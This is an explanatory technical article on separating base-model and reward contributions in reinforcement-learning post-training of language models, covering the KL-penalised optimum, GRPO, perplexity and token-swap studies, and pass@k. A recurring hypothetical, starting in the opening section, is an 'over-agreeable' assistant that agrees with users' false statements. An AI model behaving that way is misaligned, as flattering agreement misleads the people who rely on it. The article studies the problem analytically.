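# How to tell whether a trained model's behaviour comes from its base model or from its reward

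## What does it mean for a behaviour to come from the base model or from the reward?

A large language model acquires its behaviour in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, which gives it a probability distribution over everything it might write in reply to a prompt. Post-training is whatever developers do afterwards to make that distribution more useful. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a score determines which of them become more likely. The score may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs a piece of code. When a program supplies the score, researchers call the method reinforcement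 learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the reinforcement learning stage as a loop that samples complete responses to a prompt, called rollouts, gives each one a numerical score, adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more likely, and repeats. The loop works only on text that the model already produces, so the finished model's behaviour has two obvious sources. One is the base model, which is the model before the training under study. The other is the reward signal, which consists of the scores and the information they carry about which outputs the developers want.

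The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the behaviour. Suppose a trained assistant often agrees with its users' false statements. If the reward favoured agreement, correcting the reward should help. But pretrained models reproduce many undesirable features of their training text without any reward, including offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty. If the base model already agreed too readily, a corrected reward that merely stops favouring agreement leaves the habit in place. The difference also matters when explaining an improvement. If a model becomes more accurate at mathematics, the reward may have taught it something, or the base model may have nearly been able to do it already.

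The dominant algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, GRPO samples a group of outputs (64 in that paper) and scores them. It then calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation, so outputs that score above the mean have a positive advantage and those below it have a negative one. The update raises the probability of every token in an output with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one, while a clipping rule limits how far a single update can go. Only differences in score within the group matter, so if all 64 outputs earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on that question.

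### The optimum of training with a penalty for moving away

Many training recipes, including DeepSeekMath's, penalize the model more the further it moves from its starting point. With such a penalty, an exact formula describes the model that perfect training would produce. This formula is the clearest available statement of how the base model and the reward combine.

Fix one prompt. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the base model gives to output y, π(y) for the probability after training, and r(y) for the reward. The training objective is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

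Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence, a measure in nats (units of natural logarithm) of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of each nat. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the maximum. Add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, then set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

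r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant that is the same for every output. Taking exponentials gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The trained probability is proportional to the base probability times exp(reward/β).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the trained model as the posterior. The term "base-model prior" therefore refers to the probabilities that the base model gives to outputs, and so to behaviours, before any reward is applied.

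Now take a behaviour whose outputs all earn a reward of 1, while every other output earns 0. The odds of the behaviour are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. Dividing one trained probability by the other makes Z cancel, and what remains is a sum:

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + (reward gap)/β

With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.2, the reward adds 5 nats to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 148. How much this changes the probability depends greatly on the starting probability.

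| Probability in base model | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after training | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −9.2 | −4.2 | about 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 0.4 | about 60% | 59 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 99.3% | 49 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 7.2 | 99.9% | 10 |

The reward and its contribution in log-odds are the same in every row. In percentage points, the reward's contribution ranges from 1.5 to 59 and does not consistently rise or fall with the base rate. A researcher who saw only the second row might attribute the behaviour to the reward, because it was rare before training, but might credit the base model after comparing the first two rows, because the reward was the same in both and only one model ended up showing the behaviour often. Both descriptions are correct, so the formula alone does not divide the outcome into percentage shares.

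Among outputs that earn equal rewards, the base model determines the relative probabilities. If it writes one correct proof three times as often as another, the ratio stays at three to one after training, whatever the value of β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its invalid outputs removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. A reward that checks only the final answer therefore determines whether answers are right, while tone, length and method come from the base model, except where they affect correctness.

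As an invented example, suppose the over-agreeable assistant's base model agrees with false statements 30% of the time, and a careless reward scores agreement 0.2 higher than disagreement. At β = 0.2, that difference adds 1 nat to the log-odds of agreement and raises the rate to about 54%. Correcting the mistake in the reward returns the rate to 30%. Reducing it to 1% requires actively penalising agreement, with a reward that scores it about 0.75 *below* disagreement.

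### Where real training departs from the formula

Actual runs differ from this optimum in ways that affect attribution, starting with the penalty. Some runs have no penalty. The training objective in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it, and *SAGE* (2026) lists several recent projects that removed or weakened it. Other runs keep a penalty that does little to hold the model near its pretrained state. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. At that value, a reward gap of 1 becomes 1,000 nats in the formula, enough to make almost any rewarded behaviour near-certain. The developers also replaced the reference model with the latest trained model every 400 steps in a run of 10,400, so from the first replacement on, the penalty measured distance from a model that the reward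 had already shifted.

Without a penalty, the objective doesn't depend on the base model. Korbak and colleagues point out that pure reward maximisation favours putting all probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several outputs if they tie. With a right-or-wrong reward, all correct answers tie, so every distribution over them gets the same perfect score. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a differential equation to describe training under an imperfect verifier. In that description, the share of bad outputs goes to 0 or 1 when there is no penalty, and settles in between for any positive β. The base model can still influence an unpenalised run, but only through the path that training takes, because it determines which outputs the model samples early on and therefore which ones the reward can reinforce.

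The formula is still a rough guide to such runs. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping once the model has moved a given distance, so a run that stops early may look much like a penalised one. The Bayesian account also has gaps. Korbak and colleagues concede that it does not explain why, in training on human feedback, expected reward is observed to rise roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

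Real training also stops short of the small-β optimum. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared six RLVR algorithms and found that all of them left a large gap between the trained model's success on a single attempt and the base model's success within 256 attempts. Part of a gap on test problems may be a failure to generalise from the training problems, but at the optimum there would be little gap on the training problems themselves. Sampling is one reason training falls short. If a base model produces a behaviour 1% of the time, a group of 64 rollouts contains at least one example about 47% of the time. At 0.01%, fewer than one group in 150 does. Under the formula, the rare behaviour gains the same 5 nats as the common one, but a finite run may never sample it.

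GRPO changes the size of the reward by dividing it by the standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses this for right-or-wrong rewards, ignoring clipping and assuming a model flexible enough to represent any distribution. If the current success rate is p, the gap between the rewards for a correct and an incorrect output grows from 1 to about 1/√(p(1 − p)). That is 2 when the model succeeds half the time, and 10 when it succeeds 1% of the time. The optimum keeps the same exponential shape, but the reward term now depends on p. Mroueh shows that the success rate moves towards a fixed point that is above the starting rate and depends on β and the reference model's success rate. The base model's success rate therefore affects the result through both the starting log-odds and the size of the reward term.

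Even with perfect training, the sum of log-odds would also be inexact for most behaviours that people care about. It assumes that every instance of a behaviour gets the same reward, but most of these behaviours are large sets of outputs with mixed rewards. Suppose a model writes computer code in 10% of its solutions to mathematics problems, and is trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The reward does not depend on whether a solution uses code. Solutions with code are correct half the time. If solutions without code are correct 40% of the time, the optimum at β = 0.2 raises the use of code from 10% to about 12%. If they are correct only 5% of the time, the same reward raises it to about 50%. The change depends on how well solutions with code score compared with the rest, weighted by the base model's own probabilities. The reward's contribution therefore cannot be calculated without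 knowing the base model, which researchers call an interaction.

### Three questions in one phrase

When someone claims that a behaviour "came from the prior", the claim can be an answer to any of these questions:

1. Was the behaviour present before training?
2. Would it have appeared under another reward?
3. Would it have appeared from another base model?

Whether a behaviour was already present depends only on the base model, so a researcher can check it without training anything. The check needs a threshold, because standard language models give every possible output some probability above zero, which means every behaviour is present in the strictest sense. A useful answer includes how often the behaviour occurred, in how many samples and with what prompt.

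The other two questions are counterfactual, and each needs a specific alternative because the answer can change with the choice. "Another reward" might mean no reward, a random one, or a more detailed reward for the same goal. "Another base model" might mean a larger model of the same family, a model from another company, or the same model after someone has deliberately altered it.

In the 1% row of the table, the behaviour was already present in about one in a hundred of the base model's replies, which suggests that it came from the base model. Under a reward indifferent to it, the behaviour would have stayed at 1%, which suggests that it came from the reward. In a base model that started at 0.01%, the same reward would have raised it only to 1.5%, which again suggests that it came from the base model. These results don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions.

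Clay and colleagues give a real example, using a single problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the right answer in 3.9% of 128 samples before training. Reinforcement learning with a plain right-or-wrong reward raised this to 10.2%, while partial credit for correct intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. The model could already produce the right answer before training, but the choice of reward determined whether it did so reliably. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model to suppress the correct answer, neither reward led it to give that answer in any sample. When they first fine-tuned it on the correct answer, the two rewards led to similar accuracy, 85.9% and 86.7%. Whether the kind of reward mattered therefore depended on the base model. One problem and 128 samples are too little to show how common this pattern is, and a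 deliberately damaged model is an unusual alternative, but the example shows that answering one of the three questions does not answer the others.

### Other causes that can pass for either influence

Some features of a trained model owe little to the base model or to the reward. The optimiser, meaning the update rule and the limits on what the model can represent, can also produce preferences. Dymetman demonstrates this on a toy model small enough to calculate exactly. Outputs are strings of three symbols, and a string earns the reward if its first and last symbols match, which nine of the 27 possible strings do. The toy policy cannot represent a link between the first symbol and the last, so it cannot copy the filtered model. With β at 0.1, training put 97% of the probability on one string of identical symbols. Six of the nine valid strings together hold about 49% in the filtered model,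 but almost none after training. The reward was equal for all nine, and the base model had spread its probability far more evenly, yet someone who saw only the result would probably attribute it to one of them. Dymetman also found a collapse at small β when the policy could represent the link, so the limits on representation are not the whole cause.

Training prompts can also mislead researchers, because they determine which of the base model's habits the reward affects. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random regardless of the output. Training on 100 mathematics prompts raised its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. When the training used 10,000 prompts from ordinary chat conversations instead, the gain on one benchmark almost disappeared and accuracy on another fell. The base model and reward were the same in both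 runs, but a researcher who had run only one could easily have attributed the result to the model or the reward. The prompt sets differed in both subject and size, so the comparison does not show which property of the prompts mattered.

Earlier fine-tuning is the hardest of these causes to separate, because the term "base model" can include models that have already been fine-tuned. The reinforcement learning in *DeepSeekMath* began from an instruction-tuned model. Yue and colleagues started from purely pretrained models for mathematics but followed common practice in using fine-tuned ones for code. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had already been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. A behaviour present in that starting model may well have come from an earlier reward, through imitation of DeepSeek-R1. Previous stages can also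 change how a model responds to the next one. Clay and colleagues applied random rewards over a broad set of prompts to three successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that each additional stage of fine-tuning delayed the point at which the model's outputs began to grow more random. A behaviour found in the "base model" can therefore be traced to pretraining only if that particular checkpoint had received no other training.

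## How probable were the trained model's outputs under the base model?

One way to find out whether a behaviour was already present in the base model is to measure how probable the trained model's outputs are under the base model. A researcher gives the trained model a prompt, samples outputs and runs each one through the base model, which assigns a probability to every token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the output's log-probability. The researcher then samples outputs from the base model on the same prompt and scores them the same way, because the trained model's scores mean little without a normal range for comparison.

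Outputs differ in length, so most studies report perplexity, which averages over tokens. For an output y of T tokens, the perplexity under the base model is exp(−log π₀(y)/T). A perplexity of 1 means the base model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 2 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a fair coin toss.

### The probability of a string and the probability of a behaviour

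Suppose a trained model's output has an average surprisal of 0.3 nats per token under the base model, which is a perplexity of about 1.35. Over 1,000 tokens this adds up to 300 nats, so the probability of that exact output is e^−300, or about 10^−130. Almost any long text is this improbable, including the base model's own ordinary outputs, because so many other texts could have taken its place. The low probability therefore doesn't show that the base model could never have written the output.

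A behaviour is a set of strings, and its probability is the sum of the strings' probabilities. The over-agreeable assistant from the previous section can word its agreement with a false statement in so many ways that each wording has a negligible probability, even if it agrees 30% of the time. Researchers can't list every wording, so they estimate the sum by sampling replies from the base model and classifying them. If the model agrees in 300 of 1,000 replies, the estimate is 30%, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

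Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, define a model's chance of solving a question as the total probability of all correct completions. They also found that strings and behaviours can change in opposite directions: after RLVR, some models' next tokens became less predictable on average, while their final answers became more concentrated. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to methods of solving problems. It compares solutions from before and after reinforcement learning and finds a shift in how often models use each reasoning strategy. The probability of any single solution would not reveal this shift.

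Perplexity can also hide a rare event that decides the outcome. Suppose the first word of a reply settles whether the assistant agrees, and the base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.001. That word adds 6.9 nats to the reply's total negative log-probability. Averaged over a reply of 1,000 tokens, this addition raises the perplexity only from about 1.350 to 1.359. A reply that the base model would begin this way once in a thousand attempts therefore has almost the same perplexity as one it would write routinely.

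### The average log-ratio

Scoring each output under both models gives more information. For an output y, define the log-ratio as

L(y) = log π(y) − log π₀(y)

where π is the trained model and π₀ the base model. The average of L over outputs sampled from the trained model estimates D, the KL divergence that the penalty in the previous section limits. L is a sum over tokens, so small differences accumulate. An average difference of 0.02 nats a token changes perplexity by only 2%, but over 5,000 tokens it comes to 100 nats, which makes a typical output about 10^43 times more probable under the trained model than under the base model.

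D also sets a floor on how rare a behaviour can have been. Suppose every output of the trained model shows behaviour B. The base probability of B is then at least the sum of π₀(y) over all the outputs that the trained model can produce. Each π₀(y) equals π(y) · exp(−L(y)), so this sum is the average of exp(−L) over the trained model's outputs. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

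π₀(B) ≥ e^−D

If the trained model always shows the behaviour and D is 3 nats, the base model showed it at least 5% of the time. If the trained model shows the behaviour with probability q, the lower bound becomes exp(−(D + h)/q), where h is the entropy of the yes-or-no outcome, −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). With D = 3, this gives 4.6% for q = 0.99, so exp(−D) is a good approximation when the trained model nearly always shows the behaviour. For q = 0.5, the bound is only 0.06%.

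A small D proves that the behaviour was fairly common under the base model, but a large D does not prove that it was rare, because the difference may come from wording, layout or anything else that training changed. A drift of 0.02 nats a token over 5,000 tokens gives D = 100, which puts the floor on the behaviour's base-model probability at about 10^−44, too low to be useful. Researchers can often get a higher floor by measuring only the part of the output that shows whether the behaviour occurred. If the first 50 tokens show whether the assistant agrees, the same drift gives D = 1 over those tokens, so the base model must have agreed at least 37% of the time.

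The log-ratio L can also be used to check the measurement. If the samples come from the base model and are scored with the same settings used to generate them, the average of L over those samples cannot exceed zero, and the chance that a single sample has a log-ratio of c or more is at most e^−c.

### What perplexity studies have found

Yue and colleagues used perplexity to test whether RLVR gives a model new ways of reasoning. They took two problems from the 2024 AIME and sampled 16 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from a version trained with RLVR. They also collected eight responses from OpenAI's o1 for comparison. The base model's perplexities on the trained model's responses matched the lower part of the range for its own responses. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution.

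Two problems are a small sample, and the comparison range is wide. Yue and colleagues gave the base model no worked examples in the prompt, to keep the comparison fair, and they report that base models prompted this way often produce unformatted or nonsensical responses. Such responses may extend the top of the base model's range. If so, a result in the lower part of the range may show little more than that the trained model writes coherently.

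Comparing the trained model's outputs with only the base model's *correct* responses would be a stricter test. At the small-β optimum for a right-or-wrong reward, the two sets would have the same distribution of base-model perplexities. However, *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes that studies have found that models become less diverse after RLVR. If the trained model's outputs had lower perplexity than the base model's correct ones, that would suggest training had narrowed the model more than the reward required.

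In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) sampled responses to problems from MATH-500, a standard test set, at successive checkpoints of an RLVR run and scored them under the base model. Perplexity fell as training went on, meaning that the responses became more probable under the base model. The researchers also scored the base model's original responses under each checkpoint. There perplexity rose, and it was even higher for correct responses than for the full set. The trained model was therefore concentrating on the responses that were already most probable under the base model, rather than moving towards text that was improbable under it.

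Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the way the model learns from its own samples. In the basic policy-gradient update, an output's contribution is its advantage multiplied by its current probability and by the gradient of its log-probability. A correct but improbable response therefore has little effect, and when two correct responses compete, the more probable one gains more. They also found that correct solutions had low perplexity under the base model on problems where accuracy rose during training, and high perplexity on problems where it fell. This suggests that the base model influenced which problems the training helped, although problems with predictable solutions may also be easier in other ways.

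Another design scores the same text under a model before and after training. Wu and colleagues took solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 and scored them under two models. The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small fine-tuned model, and the trained model was ProRL, a version of it after long reinforcement learning. On OlympiadBench questions that only ProRL had solved, training lowered the perplexity of DeepSeek-R1's solutions from 1.41 to 1.28 and that of Sonnet's from 1.65 to 1.38. On questions that only the starting model had solved, training raised perplexity from 1.17 to 1.25 for DeepSeek-R1's solutions and from 1.51 to 1.83 for Sonnet's.

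The change in perplexity therefore followed the change in success, though the first group contained fewer than ten questions. The absolute level was a poorer guide, because perplexity was low (1.41) on questions the starting model had failed to solve in thousands of attempts. That model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it was probably familiar with DeepSeek-R1's prose whether or not it could find the solution.

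### Long tasks with many actions

The accumulation of small differences matters most for agents, models that work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied agents' attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They held the history of each attempt fixed and measured how surprising each action was under the base model. The average was 12.20 nats for the trained agent's actions and 10.25 for the base agent's, and the two distributions overlapped substantially. Their formula adds up the surprise of every token in an action, so the gap of about 2 nats means that a typical trained action is about seven times less probable under the base model than a typical base action.

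Zhu and colleagues then added up the log-ratio over complete attempts. The total reached about 228 nats for the trained agent's successful attempts, compared with 26 for the base agent's. They conclude that each step can be plausible under the base model while the whole sequence is extremely improbable. They suggest this may explain why the trained agent kept its advantage when both agents had many attempts at each task.

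The explanation is reasonable, but these numbers only partly support it. The figures of 12.20 and 10.25 cover only actions, while the log-ratio also includes the reasoning the agent writes before acting, so some of the 228 nats may reflect a change in how the agent words that reasoning. The total also describes particular sequences of actions, and the base model may be well able to complete a task that has many solutions even if each successful sequence is improbable.

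The figure of 26 is a problem because it is a positive log-ratio on the base agent's own attempts. Selecting successful attempts can push the average above zero, but not by that much. Even if only 1% of the base agent's attempts succeeded, the chance that a given success had a log-ratio of 26 or more would be less than one in a billion. The most likely cause is a mismatch between sampling and scoring. If the researchers sampled at a temperature below 1 (which favours the most probable tokens) and scored at 1, a trained model that had become more confident could give higher probabilities than the base model even to the base model's own text. The gap between 228 and 26 is still evidence of a large shift, but 228 is not a reliable estimate of D.

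### Swapping tokens between the two models

Researchers compare two models one token at a time to find where they differ, which averages and totals do not show. The method was first used outside mathematics. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) examined models after alignment tuning, the mixture of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It counted a position in the assistant's output as shifted if the chosen token was not among the base model's three most probable tokens. *Nudging* (2024) describes that paper as finding significant shifts at only a small set of positions. It used the same cutoff on models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo families, and found that the base and aligned models disagreed more often where the base model was uncertain. Inserting the aligned model's tokens at those positions can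 make a base model behave more like an assistant.

This extends to some behaviours more than others. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that simple token-level changes to a base model reproduced the aligned model's safety and avoidance of toxic language, but did not fully match its performance on arithmetic word problems or on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. But alignment tuning combines imitation with reward, so none of this work isolates the effect of the reward.

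In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained with RLVR, mainly two versions of Qwen2.5-32B. One was trained with SimpleRL, a fairly conservative GRPO recipe, and the other with DAPO, a GRPO variant that drops the KL penalty and allows larger increases in token probability. At every position in each trained model's responses to AIME problems, they compared its next-token distribution with the base model's. They measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It ranges from 0 to about 0.69 nats and stays finite even when the sampling settings exclude a token from one model's distribution.

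The divergence between the base and trained models was near zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Where the models did diverge, the trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. That token had a base probability below 0.01 at only about 5% of these positions for DAPO and almost none for SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues note that these rare cases may still matter, since they were more common in DAPO, the stronger model.

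They then tested whether the divergent positions accounted for the gain in accuracy. In the forward test, the base model wrote the response, but the trained model supplied the next token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The reverse test started from the trained model and inserted the base model's tokens. They capped the number of insertions and raised the cap step by step. The table gives the point at which accuracy roughly reached the other model's level, not counting insertions that left the token unchanged.

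| Test set and training | Direction | Tokens changed per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | trained tokens into base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | base tokens into trained | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | trained tokens into base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | base tokens into trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
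| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | trained tokens into base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | base tokens into trained | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | below 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | trained tokens into base | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | base tokens into trained | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | below 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the cap on insertions rose, so the gain was spread over many small decisions. Part of this result is guaranteed, because with a threshold of zero and unlimited insertions, the forward test would run the trained model and the reverse test would run the base model. The informative finding is how few insertions were enough. The reverse test may overstate the effect of the base tokens, because switching between models mid-response could itself lower accuracy. On AIME 2025, the SimpleRL model with base tokens inserted scored below 4%, worse than the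 base model's 5.3%.

A few changed tokens can reflect a lot of selection, because the base model may be very unlikely to choose all of them even when each is plausible on its own. If each of the 38 tokens in the first row had a base probability of 0.3, the base model would make all 38 choices with a probability of about 10^−20. This is not the probability of solving the problem, since other sets of choices would also lead to correct answers.

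*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment but makes a stronger claim, that RLVR selects among abilities the base model already has and does not add any. The researchers compared four pairs of base and trained models on MATH-500 with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The two models' most probable tokens differed at 1% to 4% of positions, and the trained model's token was outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of positions. When the researchers replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, accuracy matched the trained model's exactly.

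Greedy decoding makes this exact match inevitable, so it isn't evidence for the claim. If the trained model supplies every token on which the two models disagree, the finished text will be identical to what the trained model would have written alone. The control, which inserted random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens, did no better than the base model alone, which shows that arbitrary changes at those positions don't help.

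In a more informative test, they inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the base model's own entropy (how evenly it spreads its probability over possible next tokens) exceeded a fixed threshold, without checking whether the models disagreed there. This affected between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained model on one of the four pairs, came close on another and clearly improved on the base model for the remaining two. The base model's uncertainty therefore largely predicts where training matters, but the tokens inserted at those positions still came from the trained model, and so from the reward. The training method that Akgül and colleagues propose as a replacement for reinforcement learning also depends on the information in the reward. It uses only the base model's own rollouts, but labels each one as correct or incorrect, which is what the reward supplies in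 RLVR.

The changes are sparse partly because the model is trained on its own outputs. Meng and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed token distributions much more widely than DAPO did. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports the same contrast with the ranking method. After supervised fine-tuning, the model kept the base model's top-ranked token at only 78.9% of positions, while GRPO changed substantially less. Small shifts are therefore to be expected from reinforcement learning whether or not the reward was responsible for the behaviour.

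### Does low perplexity mean that the prior caused the behaviour?

Low perplexity under the base model is evidence that a behaviour was present before training, but it cannot show what would have happened under a different reward. In the previous section, for example, a reward raised a behaviour from 1% to about 60%. At the optimum, the trained model shows this behaviour through the same outputs as the base model, only more often. The starting odds of 1 to 99 add about 4.6 nats to the surprisal of such an output, which is less than 0.005 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. The outputs would therefore look normal on a perplexity test, even though the behaviour would have stayed at 1% without the reward.

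The reward may even have most of its effect on low-perplexity text. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) measured how much RLVR updates changed token probabilities and found that the largest changes were concentrated in low-perplexity responses. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which the reward favoured one of two familiar methods. Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve problems by writing code and sometimes in ordinary language. On the training problems, ordinary language was more accurate at the start, and it gradually displaced code during RLVR. The same shift occurred on Minerva, a test set on which code had been more accurate. Both methods were common in the base model, so low perplexity would have been consistent with either outcome. The difference in accuracy on the training problems better explains why ordinary language displaced code.

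High perplexity is just as ambiguous, because it may reflect the conditions of the test, especially the prompt. A pretrained model may give an assistant's reply a low probability only because the special markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's were rare in its training data. A few worked examples in the prompt could make the same reply much more probable. To study which outputs the reward could act on, researchers should use the training prompt, since the rollouts came from it. To find out whether the base model can show the behaviour at all, they need to try several prompts. The choice of problems can also mislead, because low perplexity may mean that the model memorised the answers during pretraining. This possibility becomes important when the rewards are random.

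Lengthening a response can lower both its perplexity and its total probability under the base model. Suppose a response has 500 tokens with a surprisal of 0.5 nats each, and training adds another 500 tokens that mostly repeat earlier steps, at 0.1 nats each. Perplexity falls from about 1.65 to 1.35, which makes the longer response look more typical of the base model. But its total log-probability drops from −250 to −300 nats, so the exact text is far less probable. Reporting both numbers, or comparing only the first few hundred tokens of each response, avoids this confusion.

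Lowering the sampling temperature can reduce perplexity without any training. If the base model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, sampling at a temperature of 1 gives an average negative log-probability of 0.61 nats, while always choosing the likelier token gives 0.36. A base model sampled at a low temperature would therefore pass the test that Yue and colleagues applied, and reinforcement learning often makes a model more confident in a similar way. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the trained model's output entropy at a temperature of 0.6 was 0.22, less than half the base model's. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature to 0.9 to match the base model's entropy when they compared success over repeated attempts. Perplexity comparisons need the same adjustment, and also a sample from the base model at a lower temperature. If that sample has the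 same perplexity as the trained model's outputs, the low perplexity reflects greater confidence, which a change of temperature can produce without any reward.

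## Could the base model already do it, given enough attempts?

Perplexity is computed on text that the trained model has already written. A more direct test of whether a behaviour was present before training is to give the base model the same task many times and count the successes. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct, averaged over the problems in a test set. If the base model catches up with the trained model when both get hundreds of attempts, many researchers conclude that training was elicitation, meaning that the base model could already produce the behaviour and training made it more frequent. Others report trained models that solve problems the base model never solved. Part of this disagreement comes from the limits of what pass@k can detect.

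### What pass@k measures

If each output is correct with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers sample n outputs for a problem, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. The standard estimator is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong outputs. With four samples, one of them correct, and k = 2, there are six possible pairs and three of them miss the correct output, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting c/n into the first formula would give 1 − 0.75² = 0.44, and on average that shortcut comes out too low. The estimator above is unbiased, so over many repetitions it averages to the true value. When k equals n, though, it can only be 0 or 1 for each problem, because a single success counts as a full solution.

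The formula rises steeply with k, which hides differences between common and rare behaviours.

| Success rate per attempt | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | above 99.9% |
| 10% | 81% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 60% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts and one that succeeds on 60% differ by only eight points at pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that GRPO training raised Qwen2.5-7B's single-attempt success on MATH-500 from 34.5% to 74.4%, but its pass@256 only from 96.2% to 97.2%. Someone who saw only the pass@256 results would think training had done almost nothing.

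A base model that fails every attempt may still be able to succeed occasionally. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or slightly less than 3/n. After 64 failures, the rate could still be as high as 4.6%. Wu and colleagues calculate a limit of about 0.037% for 8,192 failures.

Even a rate of 0.037% may be high enough to matter in training. If a behaviour can occur in reply to any prompt, a run with 10,000 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt would produce it almost 60 times in 160,000 rollouts, and the reward could reinforce it each time. Strictly, a model's support is the set of outputs to which it gives non-zero probability, which for a standard language model includes every possible text. Researchers therefore use an empirical version, the set of problems the model solves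 at least once in a stated number of samples.

### The finding that base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The trained versions came from SimpleRL, which trained each model on GSM8K and MATH problems and rewarded correct answers but not formatting. The researchers drew 128 samples per problem on some test sets and 1,024 on others, using a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which discards the least probable tokens at each step.

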